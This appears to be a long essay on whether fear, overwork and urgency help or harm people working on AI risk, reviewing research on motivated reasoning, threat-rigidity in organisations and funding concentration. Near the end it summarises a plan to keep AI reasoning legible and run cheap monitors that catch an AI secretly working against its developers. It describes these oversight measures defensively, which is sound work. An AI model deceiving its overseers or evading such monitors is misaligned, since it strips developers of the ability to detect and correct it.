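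People who work on AI risk rarely lack a sense of mission. Many believe they are helping to prevent the worst disaster in history, and the need for speed seems obvious to them. They are much less likely to be protected from interruptions. A researcher who answers messages from four projects all day is on a treadmill, however important she thinks each project is. Because people on a mission had both belief in their work and protection from interruptions, the diaries can't show how much creativity belief alone would preserve. They do suggest that low to moderate pressure is usually best, which counts against both constant alarm and having no deadlines.

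### Three tasks in AI risk work

The evidence gives different advice for different tasks, so it's worth working through a few.

An engineer whose experiment keeps crashing can usually trust her first hunch. Software is regular, she has seen similar errors many times, and she can test a fix in minutes. If she's wrong, she loses very little and learns something, so she should try fixes without much deliberation. The dangerous bugs produce a plausible result instead of an error message. For example, if some of the test questions have leaked into a model's training data, the model will look better than it is, and nothing will crash. She gets no prompt feedback about such mistakes, so she has reason to check slowly exactly when the results look good and the deadline is close.

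Suppose a legislative committee publishes an AI bill on a Friday and accepts comments until Monday, which gives three people at a safety organisation 72 hours to respond. They can't weigh every clause, and if they analyse each section thoroughly in order, they may never reach the section that matters. They would do better to skim the whole bill first for answers to the few questions they consider most important, such as which AI systems it covers and who can check whether companies comply. It also makes sense to cancel everything else until Monday, since the deadline is real and the work is important.

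Their intuitions deserve different amounts of trust. A lawyer who has read a hundred bills may spot a loophole in a definition within seconds, and she is probably right, because drafting errors recur and courts and colleagues have corrected her before. Her feeling that the bill would make AI safer overall deserves less trust, because nobody has had much chance to learn to judge that well. If the organisation has compared several policies in quieter months, it can draw on that work, much as Eisenhardt's fast executives drew on figures they already had. If it hasn't, it might limit its comments to the drafting. It could also ask whether the bill is worth a weekend's work or only seems so because comments close on Monday.

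Choosing a research direction for five years is the hardest of the three. Most researchers make only a handful of such choices in a career and may wait years to learn how one turned out, so by Kahneman and Klein's test they have little basis for a reliable intuition. They can take their time, though. Suppose a researcher has a 50% chance of picking a useful direction today and would have a 55% chance after more thought. If she has five years to work, the extra thought is worthwhile if it takes less than about five and a half months. If she expects to have only one year, it is worthwhile if it takes less than about a month.

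So short timelines shrink the time worth spending on the decision roughly in proportion, but a month is still far longer than most people in a hurry would allow. She will find it harder to judge whether thinking can raise her chances at all. If she would only be rereading the same arguments, she is like the engineer whose experiments favour the better method half the time. She would learn more from trying two or three directions side by side for a few weeks, with some idea beforehand of what would count against each. She should also fix a date for the decision, since people with too long to choose may overestimate how hard the choice is and keep putting it off.

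## Effort, fear and biased reasoning

A researcher can spend months choosing a project and still choose badly because she strongly wants one of the answers to be true. Most people who work on AI risk want to believe that their work helps. In *A simple argument for trying less hard*, Elias Schmied (2026) argues that this is a reason for them to put in less effort.

### Schmied's argument

People who warn against overwork usually talk about burnout. Schmied's argument, which he published in June 2026, would apply even to someone who never burned out. By "trying hard" he means working very hard, pushing yourself to the brink and being intensely goal-directed. He reasons as follows:

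1. People who work on AI risk face a lot of sign uncertainty, which means they don't know whether their work does more good than harm.
2. They should therefore guard their reasoning carefully, so that they don't do harm on average.
3. Trying very hard distorts reasoning. It makes people more prone to motivated reasoning (bending the evidence towards a conclusion they want) and leaves them less slack to reflect.
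4. Other things being equal, they should therefore try less hard.

Schmied gives many examples of how safety work could backfire. Bad regulation can make things worse, and activists can turn people against their cause. Half-useful research may give companies and the public a false sense of security. If future AIs turn out to matter morally, controlling them could itself be wrong. Safety work may also speed up AI development, and he says it contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He is sceptical of several of these worries but thinks nobody should neglect them. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who is excited to work on AI safety but puts the odds that such work does good at worse than 51 to 49.

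Schmied doesn't say how much less people should try. He admits that he doesn't know how hard they try now and that arguments for trying even harder might outweigh his.

### Why it affects longtermists more

Longtermists give great weight to how their actions affect the distant future. Schmied thinks they are much less certain whether their work helps or harms than someone in global health who cares about near-term welfare. Nobody can count how many future people an AI law has saved in the way that a mosquito-net charity can count malaria cases.

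Suppose a researcher's projects do good with probability *q* and otherwise do an equal amount of harm. An hour of her work is then worth 2*q* − 1 on average. If she goes from 40 hours a week to 60 and her judgement suffers, *q* falls to *q*′. She breaks even when 60(2*q*′ − 1) = 40(2*q* − 1), so losing a third of her margin above 50% cancels the gain from the extra hours.

| Chance of doing good at 40 hours | Chance at which 60 hours is no better | Loss of judgement she can afford |
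|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 66.7% | 8.3 points |
| 55% | 53.3% | 1.7 points |
| 51% | 50.7% | 0.3 points |

For someone as unsure as Karnofsky, a loss of judgement too small to detect would cancel the benefit of 20 extra hours. If she could raise her chance of doing good rather than harm from 51% to 55% by thinking harder about her work, each hour would become five times as valuable, a gain that no amount of overtime could match. The numbers are less extreme if the good outcomes are bigger than the bad ones. They also show only how little distortion would cancel the benefit of extra hours, and Schmied still has to show that effort causes any.

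A commenter called Vasco asked why global health work should be treated as less uncertain, since handing out bed nets also affects the distant future and may affect the welfare of tiny animals in the soil. Schmied replied that people who aren't longtermists face less uncertainty about how to achieve what they want. That is true only of people who don't count those effects. A longtermist who donates to a malaria charity because of its effects on later generations faces the same uncertainty as the AI researcher.

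### Does effort distort reasoning?

In a footnote, Schmied calls this claim "well-known in psychology" but cites no study, and he says that Opus 4.8, an Anthropic AI model, wrote the sentence stating it. He also offers a more speculative reason from active inference, a theory in which beliefs and desires are both expectations about the world. If so, wanting anything would distort how people see things. But that would apply to someone with a mild interest in AI safety as well as to someone obsessed with it, so it can't settle how hard to work.

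Ziva Kunda's 1990 review, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, supports part of his claim. In one of her experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, while men showed no such difference. Kunda also argued that people reach the conclusion they want only when they can build a case for it that would look reasonable to an outsider.

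That limit gives little protection in AI risk work, because the evidence about whether a project helps is so ambiguous that a clever person could build a reasonable-looking case for almost any project. Sign uncertainty therefore makes good reasoning more important and motivated reasoning easier.

But Kunda's review distinguished people who want a particular conclusion from people who want an accurate one, and found that those who want accuracy think more carefully. It therefore doesn't show that effort is the problem. A researcher who works very hard to find out whether her project is harmful should reason better than one who makes little effort. The caffeine drinkers played down a danger, so motivated reasoning can also make people complacent. An engineer with a large stake in an AI company may be as biased about the risk as an activist who has given up a career to fight it.

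People can also go wrong by continuing to back a choice because it was their own. In 1976 Barry Staw asked 240 business students to act as executives funding research at a company with two divisions. Some chose which division would get $10 million, while others inherited that choice from someone else. They all then learned how the funded division had performed and split another $20 million between the two. Students who had chosen a division that did badly gave it about $13 million of the new money. The other students gave the division funded first about $8 million to $9 million.

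Psychologists call this escalating commitment. A director who started a research programme and hears that it is failing may respond the same way. Because clear results in AI safety can take years, she can keep explaining away bad news longer than a sales manager could. Staw varied who was responsible for the decision, though, and did not test the effect of how hard the students worked. A director on a 35-hour week who chose the programme herself may be more biased about it than an overworked colleague who inherited it.

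Lisa Ordóñez and colleagues come closer to what Schmied means by being goal-directed. In *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), they argued that specific, demanding goals can make people neglect whatever the goal leaves out. They cited an experiment in which students corrected a paragraph with grammar and content errors. Students told to do their best were more likely to fix both kinds of error than students told to look for one. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who had spent decades showing that demanding goals improve performance, objected that the paper relied too heavily on anecdotes. The proofreading result is still plausible, and a safety organisation that has promised its funder twelve papers a year could easily neglect work that doesn't count towards the twelve.

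These studies support a narrower claim than Schmied's. People who want a particular answer, chose the project themselves or are pursuing a specific target tend to judge the evidence worse or miss things. Those conditions often go with long hours, but none of the studies varied how long people worked.

Other people's expectations can have a similar effect. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, a LessWrong post, describes a researcher who is pretty sure that alignment will be solved by default. When he says so, people ask whether he is more than 99% sure, and whether he shouldn't keep working for the sake of the remaining 1%. The post concedes that "1% of huge is huge", but argues that people ought to notice that his top priority has just become arguably a hundred times less important. His colleagues may be right that he should stay, but nobody could realistically become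 certain enough to satisfy them, so he would have to keep working whatever he learned.

### Objections to trying less hard

One reader, Michael, thought Schmied's argument was obviously correct but objected to calling the advice "trying less hard". Reflecting on whether you are doing the right thing can be hard work too, so he suggested telling people not to rush so hard in a direction they had already fixed. Schmied admitted he was unhappy with his framing but held that consciously trying to be more objective may not be enough to undo the distortion. Kunda's findings about accuracy support Michael's view, although someone who sets out to check her own project may still end up defending it.

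Another reader, Toby, suspected that only the group has to reason well, as in a court, where the prosecution and the defence each know in advance what they will argue and the better case can still win. Schmied answered that groups reason better than their members when mistakes have consequences, as when a firm that misreads its customers goes bankrupt, but that nobody gets such feedback about the distant future. He also guessed that the most influential people in the field are often the ones who try hardest, so deferring to them could make matters worse.

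A court works partly because its two lawyers are biased in opposite directions and the judge has no stake in the case. AI safety has something similar on certain questions, such as whether a pause is feasible. People at AI companies and their outside critics disagree loudly about this, and onlookers can learn from the argument. But nearly everyone who earns a living in the field has a reason to favour the same answer on whether the field as a whole does more good than harm, so their errors won't cancel out.

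Toby also objected that doing less isn't neutral. If people are as responsible for what they allow as for what they do, someone who steps back and lets a disaster happen is not blameless. Schmied agreed and said he didn't endorse doing nothing. He argued that distorted reasoning lowers the expected value of acting, and that people should weigh this against everything else. The objection doesn't defeat his argument, which only compares more effort with less, but the argument doesn't support cutting back to avoid blame.

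Schmied fantasises about a division of labour in the field in which someone who tries extremely hard admits that the work has left them unable to think clearly about it, and warns others to be careful about listening to them. He says he might well respect such a person more, but points out that nobody ever says this.

### What fear does to attention

Fear and effort often occur together, but they are distinct. Easterbrook (1959), in *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior*, proposed that emotional arousal reduces the range of cues people use, so that they keep using central cues but drop those that are only occasionally or partly relevant. This could explain why emotion sometimes improves performance and sometimes harms it, since a frightened person may do better on a simple task but worse on one where a minor detail matters.

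Gable and Harmon-Jones (2010), in *The Blues Broaden, but the Nasty Narrows*, argued that a feeling narrows attention when it strongly drives people to approach or avoid something, whether or not it is pleasant. In their experiments, disgust narrowed attention and sadness broadened it. A later review from the same line of research, *Does Negative Affect Always Narrow and Positive Affect Always Broaden the Mind?*, classes fear and stress as strongly motivating. Strong desire seems to narrow attention as well. Noguchi and Tomoike (2016), in *Strongly-motivated positive affects induce faster responses to local than global information*, showed people large letters made of small ones and found that strongly motivating positive feelings made them respond faster to the small letters than to the large ones.

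This is about the closest the research gets to Schmied's idea that wanting something changes what people perceive, but spotting a small letter inside a big one is very different from noticing that a research programme has stopped making sense. The effect may also be fragile. *No Correlation Between Mood or Motivation and the Processing* found no such link in online replications of two experiments of this type, including one that Gable and Harmon-Jones published in 2008. Not all bad feelings impair judgement. *Don't Worry, Be Sad!* reviews experiments in which negative moods reduced errors of judgement. Someone who is sad about AI risk may think about it better than someone who is panicking, though nobody has tested this on people in the field.

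### Valentine's review date

Valentine's *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) is the most direct attack on fear as a strategy. Valentine, who joined the rationalist community in 2011, thinks that people who worry about AI have spent about two decades frightening others into donating, recruiting or joining them. He accepts that alarm makes sense in a burning house, but argues that if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades and nobody has a quick way out, alarm will exhaust and frighten people without saving them.

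He therefore proposed that people pause in January 2028, 31 months after he was writing, and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation feels basically the same. He compares this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to a broker to sell a share if it falls to a set price. Investors give it in advance because they know they will find reasons to hold on. He wasn't asking anyone to calm down in 2025, and had pre-ordered Yudkowsky's new book about the danger.

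Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, replied that the date didn't match what people had forecast. Most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, and few expected anything terrible before 2028. If 2028 arrived without a disaster, that would not contradict about 80% of the predictions on record.

A numerical example illustrates the objection. Suppose someone thinks two views are equally likely. On one, the alarm is justified and there is a 10% chance of disaster by January 2028. On the other, the alarm is misplaced and the chance is zero. If no disaster happens by then, her confidence in the alarm should fall only from 50% to 47%. If the alarmed view had implied an 80% chance, her confidence should fall to 17%. Reaching January 2028 without a disaster could therefore discredit the few people who had confidently predicted one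 by then.

Valentine conceded that he had made some wrong assumptions and that a common review date was much harder to set than he had thought. But he said Habryka had answered a different question. Valentine wanted to know what people would observe if their sense of doom came more from distress than from the facts. He compared the community's talk to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to rise in pitch forever.

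Forecasts have not behaved much like that. In the same discussion, Kokotajlo said that his timelines had lengthened by about a year over the previous year, which had been really nice psychologically. In April 2026 he shortened them again. METR's measurements and the attack on Hugging Face also don't depend on anyone's state of mind, so it's already hard to claim that the situation feels basically as it did in mid-2025. Valentine's condition will probably go unmet, but that would be little evidence of whether fear has improved anyone's judgement in the meantime.

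He reports that over the years he has seen people justify bad means by their ends, dismiss others as "NPCs" (game characters that no player controls) and deceive people about what their projects were for. He says his own past isn't pristine either. This is useful insider testimony, but his belief that the fear strategy caused this behaviour is an inference. Status-seeking or competition for money could have produced much of it.

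His explanation of the fear's origin is far more speculative. He suggests that many very smart people may carry trauma from before they could speak, and that talk of doom is a way for an inner infant to cry out to be held. He says he isn't sure this is right, admits it would be hard to disprove, and offers no evidence that people who worry about AI had worse infancies than others. Another commenter thought the end of the world appeals to people because it excuses them from dealing with overdue bills and dirty dishes. Both explanations fit the same behaviour, and neither is evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

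One commenter suggested checking whether people give emotionally gripping subjects more attention than they deserve. He argued that timeline forecasting is more gripping than it is strategically important, and that the reverse is true of research into how AI models work internally. If people favor the gripping subjects, distress is probably influencing their choices. His impression was that a majority of people in AI safety do this, but not all. This is a much better question than whether anyone had a hard infancy, but the answer depends on who decides how much attention each subject deserves.

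The evidence for exhaustion is somewhat firmer. *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (2026) describes distress as widespread among the roughly 80 people his team surveyed, who work on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and similar problems. Some of that distress presumably has nothing to do with short timelines, since the survey included people who work on animal welfare.

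### Panic and small projects

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which organises protests for a pause in AI development. In a November 2024 post for the group, she argued that panic about AI risk makes people less effective. People attracted to the group often became frustrated with protests, which need a lot of cooperation and start small. They preferred to hope that a tweet or video would go viral. One person can attempt that in an afternoon, but she thinks it has little expected value. Her strategy would take three to six years, with benefits along the way, and some people told her that this timeline meant she wasn't taking the problem seriously.

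She was well placed to make these observations, but her explanations for them are guesses, as she acknowledges. She infers that these critics really object to her not panicking, and suspects that many people repeat "three years" as a mantra because it means the ordeal will soon end, one way or the other. She may be right about some of them. But she was also defending her organisation's strategy against people who disliked it, and a member who sincerely expected superhuman AI within three years would have had good reason to dislike a plan that might take six. When a reader asked whether everyone should give up on the shortest timelines, she replied by asking whether the panicking people were really working on them, or talking themselves out of any real work because it would take too long.

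Elmore's best evidence that fear affects judgement is her own experience. A week later, in *Cutting AI Safety down to size* (2024), she described how her estimates had drifted. In 2023 she had put the chance of the worst outcomes, such as extinction or the collapse of society, at 20 to 40%. By late 2024 it felt more like 60%. She attributed some of the rise to real events, but most of it to having felt "scared and powerless" every day in between. People seldom admit this about their own forecasts. It is a single case, but it fits the kind of distortion Schmied worries about. He attributes that distortion to effort rather than fear.

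Her claims about other people's motives are weaker here too. In *Cutting AI Safety down to size* she guesses that some people in AI safety put the chance of doom above 90% because they are libertarians and would need near-certainty to accept regulation. A commenter with several years' experience of the field didn't recognise this picture and had often heard people say that even a 1, 5 or 10% chance would justify taking the risk very seriously. Elmore thinks 5% is more than enough reason to try for a pause. Her view of what people should do therefore didn't change when her own estimate rose from 20–40% to 60%, though she says that living with that much fear makes them worse at doing it.

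## How organisations respond to threat

Elmore and Schmied mostly worry about individual judgement. But many people who work on AI risk belong to an organisation, where a frightened director can change what everyone else works on. The best-known theory of how organisations react to danger comes from management research. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argued that individuals, groups and organisations all tend to become more rigid when something threatens their vital interests. (Barry Staw also ran the experiment on business students who kept funding their own bad choices.)

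"Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior" (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) proposed two mechanisms by which threat affects organisations. People take in less information, because they attend to fewer things and rely on fewer sources. Control also tightens, as fewer people have influence and decisions move up the hierarchy. Together these push people towards whatever they have practised most, a response called threat-rigidity.

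Suppose a charity's main funder may leave. The director stops reading staff suggestions and starts approving every decision herself. A junior employee has heard that another foundation wants to fund a kind of project the charity has never tried, but he can't get a meeting with her and no longer has the authority to draft a proposal alone. So the charity sends out more of its usual applications, even if nobody there prefers the old methods.

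### Individuals, groups and organisations

Staw and colleagues based their argument entirely on earlier research. For individuals, they relied largely on experiments from the 1940s and 1950s. In one experiment from that period, Emory Cowen taught people a long method for solving puzzles about measuring water with jars, then gave them puzzles that had a shorter solution. Those under stress were more likely to stick with the long method.

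Staw and colleagues predicted that an outside threat makes a group's members more united, more supportive of their leader and less tolerant of dissent. Irving Janis had already described a similar pattern, groupthink, in which close-knit groups make bad decisions because members suppress their doubts. Because every case Janis used involved an external threat, Staw and colleagues suggested that the threat might trigger groupthink. They cited an experiment in which making a group more cohesive did not worsen its decisions.

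For organisations, they used studies of crises and cutbacks, in which managers centralise authority and look for savings. They admitted that their conclusions were more speculative than they would have liked, because the three bodies of research defined threat and control in overlapping but different ways.

The theory also predicts the opposite in some conditions, which people who cite it often forget. If a group blames its own failings for the threat, or doesn't expect to win, Staw and colleagues expected its unity to weaken, its leaders to lose support and control to loosen. This makes the theory awkward to apply to AI risk. It predicts unity among activists who blame AI companies and think a campaign can stop them, but quarrels among people who think the safety field helped create those companies or that the fight is already lost. The theory can therefore explain both a disciplined movement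 and a divided one, unless somebody records beforehand whom people blame and whether they expect to succeed.

### When rigidity helps

People in an air raid should go to the shelter, as they have practised, rather than stop to work out the best response. *Strategic Response Hierarchies as Reaction to Environmental Threat* (1994) proposed that organisations keep sets of ready-made responses for familiar threats and use them in a predictable order.

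Staw and colleagues thought rigidity could make an organisation more likely to survive or more likely to die, depending on how much conditions had changed. A response that worked before may be exactly right when conditions change gradually, but rigidity makes the danger worse when they change so much that past experience no longer applies. The later review chapter *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis* similarly concludes that habitual responses sometimes work but often fail against a large, new and unforeseen threat.

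Some researchers have since defined rigidity so that it can't help. *Resilience mechanisms at work* calls a habitual response "rigidity" only if it is ineffective, and "sustainability" if it works. Under this definition, nobody can tell whether an organisation is being rigid until they know how things turned out.

AI incidents raise both familiar and unfamiliar problems. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, a security team should mostly do what it has rehearsed, such as isolating machines and replacing passwords. This training is almost no help in deciding whether alignment researchers should change their plans.

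### Testing groups under threat

In 1985 Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly published one of the earliest direct tests of the theory. They had groups run companies in a business simulation called the Tycoon Game and varied the threat through potential financial losses and time pressure. As predicted, groups under more threat used less information. But control did not become more concentrated, so the experiment supported only one of the two mechanisms.

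Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, cast more doubt on the claim about control. In their small-group experiments, stress made both leaders and other members more receptive to information from others, and a worried leader may want help. Xue (2022), in *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams*, pointed out that a crisis could shift power towards the member with the most expertise rather than the leader. A safety organisation that let its best security engineer take charge during a cyberattack would centralise control and probably improve its decisions.

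Groups can do worse under threat even without centralising. *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict* reports on a simulated conflict over values and scarce resources. Groups whose sense of threat rose a lot became worse at solving problems, whether or not they became more cohesive. Groups with high and rising cohesion also became worse, however much their sense of threat had risen, which suggests that Janis was partly right. But the measure of problem solving drew partly on his symptoms of groupthink, so it may have favoured his theory.

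The newest experiments complicate the idea that threat makes people rigid. In *Complex Decision-Making Under Threat*, Laycock (2025) built a virtual world in which the danger was part of the decision, not just a distraction. People under threat took longer to improve and finished with lower scores, but they were also less likely to keep repeating a choice and responded more to short-term rewards.

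In a further experiment on choices whose rewards could change, Laycock found that people under threat had higher learning rates. A learning rate, *α*, is how far someone moves their estimate towards the latest result:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (latest result − old estimate).

Suppose a manager rates a project at 50 out of 100 and then has a terrible week that she scores as zero. With a learning rate of 0.2, she lowers her estimate to 40, and with a rate of 0.6, to 20. The higher rate helps if the project has gone bad, but hurts if she just had an unlucky week.

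Laycock concluded that this contradicts threat-rigidity, although the same people also relied more on their existing beliefs. In an earlier paper, however, *The effects of threat on complex decision-making* (2024), Laycock, Schofield and McCall noted that the threat of an electric shock can make people slower to adapt when rewards change. These experiments tested individuals over short sessions, so they can't establish how an institute behaves over years. But they raise the possibility, which critics of emergency mode tend to overlook, that a frightened safety organisation might abandon a good plan every time a company releases a new model, rather than cling to a bad one.

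### Gambling to avoid a loss

Prospect theory, Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, seems to predict nearly the opposite of threat-rigidity. In 1979 they asked people to choose, hypothetically, between losing 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. 92% chose the gamble, even though its average loss is larger (3,200). When the same amounts were gains, 80% took the certain 3,000. People who face a loss will often take a bad risk if it gives them some chance of losing nothing.

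By that logic, a struggling firm should take bigger risks. An older tradition in management research, dating to Richard Cyert and James March in 1963, similarly holds that firms search for new methods when they miss their targets. De Schryver describes the dispute between this tradition and threat-rigidity as persistent. Much of the evidence that threatened organisations become cautious comes from ones already in decline, so it may apply mainly to those near failure. March and Zur Shapira later suggested that managers take more risks while they are thinking about a target they have missed, and fewer once they start thinking about survival.

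In a 1995 working paper, *The structuring of organizational attention and the enactment of economic adversity*, William Ocasio tried to reconcile the two sides by focusing on managers' attention. He argued that managers respond to whatever their organisation's rules, resources and relationships bring to their notice, rather than to bad results as such. For example, if two institutes lose the same grant, managers who hold a monthly meeting about new ideas may treat the loss as a reason to try them, while managers whose only regular meeting is about the budget may just make cuts. This is plausible, but a theory in which everything depends on attention can explain almost any outcome afterwards. To test it, researchers would have to record what managers were attending to before they knew what the managers decided.

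Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber (2001), in *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, offered a more testable answer. They separated two features of a threat that earlier studies had often mixed together, the likely loss of resources, which is the concern of prospect theory, and the loss of control, which they associated with threat-rigidity. They expected firms facing a likely loss of resources to act outwards, for instance by entering a new market, and firms losing control to concentrate on their own operations. They also tested whether a firm's characteristics changed its response. Threats had the effects they predicted from the literature, but opportunities did not. George et al. (2006) later combined the same two theories to explain how decision makers respond when their organisation's legitimacy is at stake.

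If that distinction is right, it matters which loss people in AI safety have in mind. A foundation that expects a catastrophe unless something changes may be tempted by long shots. A small institute that feels it has lost its influence over AI companies may turn to internal matters it can still control, such as its publication targets.

Risk is also different from novelty. A group that spends its entire reserve on a larger version of last year's programme takes a big risk without doing anything new.

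### Newspapers and the internet

Clark Gilbert's 2005 study of how American newspapers responded to the internet distinguished two kinds of inertia. Resource rigidity is a failure to change what an organisation invests in, and routine rigidity is a failure to change how it uses those investments.

Newspapers at first had little commercial reason to invest in digital media, because print advertising earned far more. Once managers saw the internet as a threat to that income, they invested heavily in digital ventures. However, they also took authority away from the people running those ventures, experimented less and relied on the resources they already had. Many of the resulting products looked like a printed newspaper on a screen.

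Some newspapers escaped this pattern. They brought in outsiders while deciding how to respond and set up the online business as a separate unit, whose staff could treat the internet as an opportunity. The parent company could still see the internet as a threat, which gave it a reason to keep funding the unit.

According to ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, Gilbert held that perceiving a threat is both necessary and sufficient to overcome resource rigidity. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a handful of newspapers, and companies often invest heavily in a new technology simply because they hope to profit. The digest describes an attempt to replicate and extend his work, made partly because of its limitations. The newspaper cases do support the more modest claim that fear can release money and make routines more rigid at the same time.

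Other research suggests why the routines become rigid. Halinski et al. (2023), in *Creativity during threat to organizational survival*, argue that managers who fear for their organisation's survival will favour employees with incremental ideas and penalise those with radical ones, because radical ideas are harder to understand and coordinate. Amabile and Conti (1999) followed a large technology firm through layoffs and found that creativity declined during them, then recovered somewhat. In both cases, though, people had reason to fear for their jobs or their organisation, which isn't quite the fear that AI risk creates.

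Rigidity isn't inevitable either. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) argue that organisations can cope well with unexpected events if they keep their money, knowledge and relationships flexible enough to use in new ways, which is another argument for slack.

### More money, fewer kinds of project

A newspaper loses income when its readers move online, but an AI safety organisation often gains income when people become frightened of AI. Its staff may fear for their lives while its budget doubles. The organisation then lacks the pressure to economise that Staw and colleagues described in threatened organisations, and only their claims about frightened individuals and groups apply easily. The loss of a major funder, as when FTX collapsed in 2022, would be a closer match.

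The research does little to explain such differences. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than four decades of threat-rigidity research and found that researchers had often neglected the theory's assumptions and core arguments. They called for more clarity about which threats cause rigid responses and under what conditions, and for studies that follow organisations over time.

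Gilbert's pattern could still appear in AI safety. Alarmed donors give more, and a foundation has to distribute the money quickly. It keeps the same reviewers and application forms, and prefers applicants who can start at once, mostly established organisations doing established kinds of work. Each grant may be sensible, but the field as a whole narrows.

Economists have a simple way to measure this. If *s* is each area's share of the funding, the effective number of areas is

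*N* = 1/Σ*s*².

Five equal areas give *N* = 5, and if one area receives everything, *N* = 1. The figures below, in millions of dollars, are invented:

| Area | Before the alarm | After the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | 3 | 28 |
| Studying how models work internally | 2 | 5 |
| Policy research | 2 | 4 |
| Alignment theory | 2 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar approaches | 1 | 1 |
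| Total | 10 | 40 |
| Effective number of areas | 4.5 | 1.9 |

Funding has quadrupled and no area lost money, but the field has become much narrower because funders favoured testing. That is reasonable if they had learned that testing was the most useful work, but rigid if they chose it because they already knew the people who do it. The funding totals would look the same in both cases.

To tell learning from rigidity, researchers would need to know what happened to projects after good and bad results. Funders who are learning should stop renewing familiar projects that fail. Rigid funders would keep renewing them and give a shrinking share to first-time applicants and new research agendas. Knowing how many people can approve a grant would also help, since threat-rigidity theory predicts that the number will fall.

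Researchers could test whether threat narrows the range of projects that funders support by comparing grant applications from the year before and the year after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. People who don't know the dates could sort the applications by type of project. The researchers would need the rejected applications as well, because a funder that receives only familiar proposals will look rigid even if it is open to new ones. If threat causes the narrowing, funders that became much more alarmed that summer should have narrowed their choices more than those that were already alarmed or stayed calm. Job advertisements could similarly show whether organisations began to recruit from a smaller range of backgrounds.

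Some of the data is already public. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and long the field's largest funder, publishes a database of its grants. Gavin Leech and others have published surveys of active research agendas in technical AI safety since 2023, and in 2025 Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked in the whole field full time. But the people compiling such lists can change their categories from year to year, so a longer list of agendas may only mean that the same work has been divided more finely.

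One public example is mild evidence against narrowing. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. But the list shows only what the funder was willing to consider, and most of the money could still have gone to three or four of those areas. The call also came more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, and grants made in response to the attack will take time to appear in any database.

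Centralised control is even harder to attribute to alarm. The field depended heavily on one foundation for years before the events of 2026, mainly because few other donors were interested. If alarm brings in new donors who make their own decisions, it could spread control more widely, which is the opposite of what Staw and colleagues would predict.

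## The case for speed and sacrifice

Defenders of emergency mode can accept much of the evidence about scarcity, fear and haste without taking the critics' advice, because an organisation can be right to hurry even when it is tired, rigid and short-sighted. If a river will flood on Thursday, it hardly matters that the people stacking sandbags are in no state to plan next year's budget.

The strongest case for speed and sacrifice is that the window for useful work may close soon, and anything finished afterwards will be worthless. A rough result that arrives in time is therefore better than a polished one that arrives too late. Many more people will work on AI risk later, so an hour of skilled work is worth more now than it will be in a few years. On this view, people who can help should work as hard as they can, even if it damages their health or leaves them unable to contribute later.

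The case for speed and sacrifice combines two arguments. Speed means choosing work that produces results early, which someone can do while working normal hours. Sacrifice means using up future capacity to get more done now. A short deadline supports both, but the case for sacrifice also depends on how much people lose by it and how easily others could replace them.

### What closes the window?

People who expect the window to close soon have different events in mind. Most are thinking of the point when AI takes over AI research, which the more aggressive forecasts put in 2027. *Have we already lost?* (2026) claims only that nobody can rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028. In a statement reprinted in *The situation we are in* (2026), METR founder Beth Barnes says the world is likely on track to develop AI that could cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, "quite possibly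 within the next few years".

The window could also close for political reasons. *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, a LessWrong post from March 2026 whose author isn't a safety researcher, argues that AI companies listen to safety-minded employees because they need them, and that this influence will fade as AI does more of the employees' work and the companies sell shares to the public. One reader objected that nothing in the post justified the figure of 12 months. The author called it a "barometer", based largely on a guess that at least one company would be public within a year.

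That is a weak basis for a date, and political opportunities can return. Six months after the post, Amodei was publicly arguing that the industry should slow down. But the post shows how someone could expect superhuman AI in 2035 and still think the best chance to influence it is now.

### Rough work in time

Defenders of speed don't need to be certain about dates. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that even people with longer timelines should give his short one at least a 10% chance, and that this was enough to require a plan. He wanted to be able to tell a hypothetical AI company what to do if it expected to have a system able to replace its top researchers by 2027 and wouldn't accept more than three months of delay.

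He assumed that researchers would make no big breakthroughs and governments would sign no major treaties. He then asked what the company must achieve at a minimum. It has to stop anyone from stealing its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and make sure that the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research isn't secretly working against its developers.

Most of Hobbhahn's top priorities could be ready quickly. He wanted companies to keep AI systems reasoning in text that people can read, and to run cheap automatic monitors that look for signs of deception. He thought nobody had tried very hard to make such monitors work in practice. If a deceptive system appeared in 2027, a crude monitor might catch it, but an elegant theory of deception finished in 2032 would come too late. He compared his plan to fitting a car with brakes but no seatbelts or airbags.

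He still wanted fundamental research on how models work, but called relying on it "too risky of a bet" if time is short. He also doubted that any company could implement all the recommended security measures within two or three years, so companies would have to choose among them.

This is a good argument for triage, and it doesn't require anyone to work 60 hours a week. Hobbhahn suspects that the outcome may depend on a few decisions that people make "with little time and under high pressure". If so, those people should not be exhausted when they make them.

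His choices also depend on who he expects to act. One commenter pointed out that the plan omits governments. Someone who shares his two-year deadline but thinks officials might intervene would instead spend the time on demonstrations of dangerous AI abilities, briefings for senior policymakers and preparations for an emergency.

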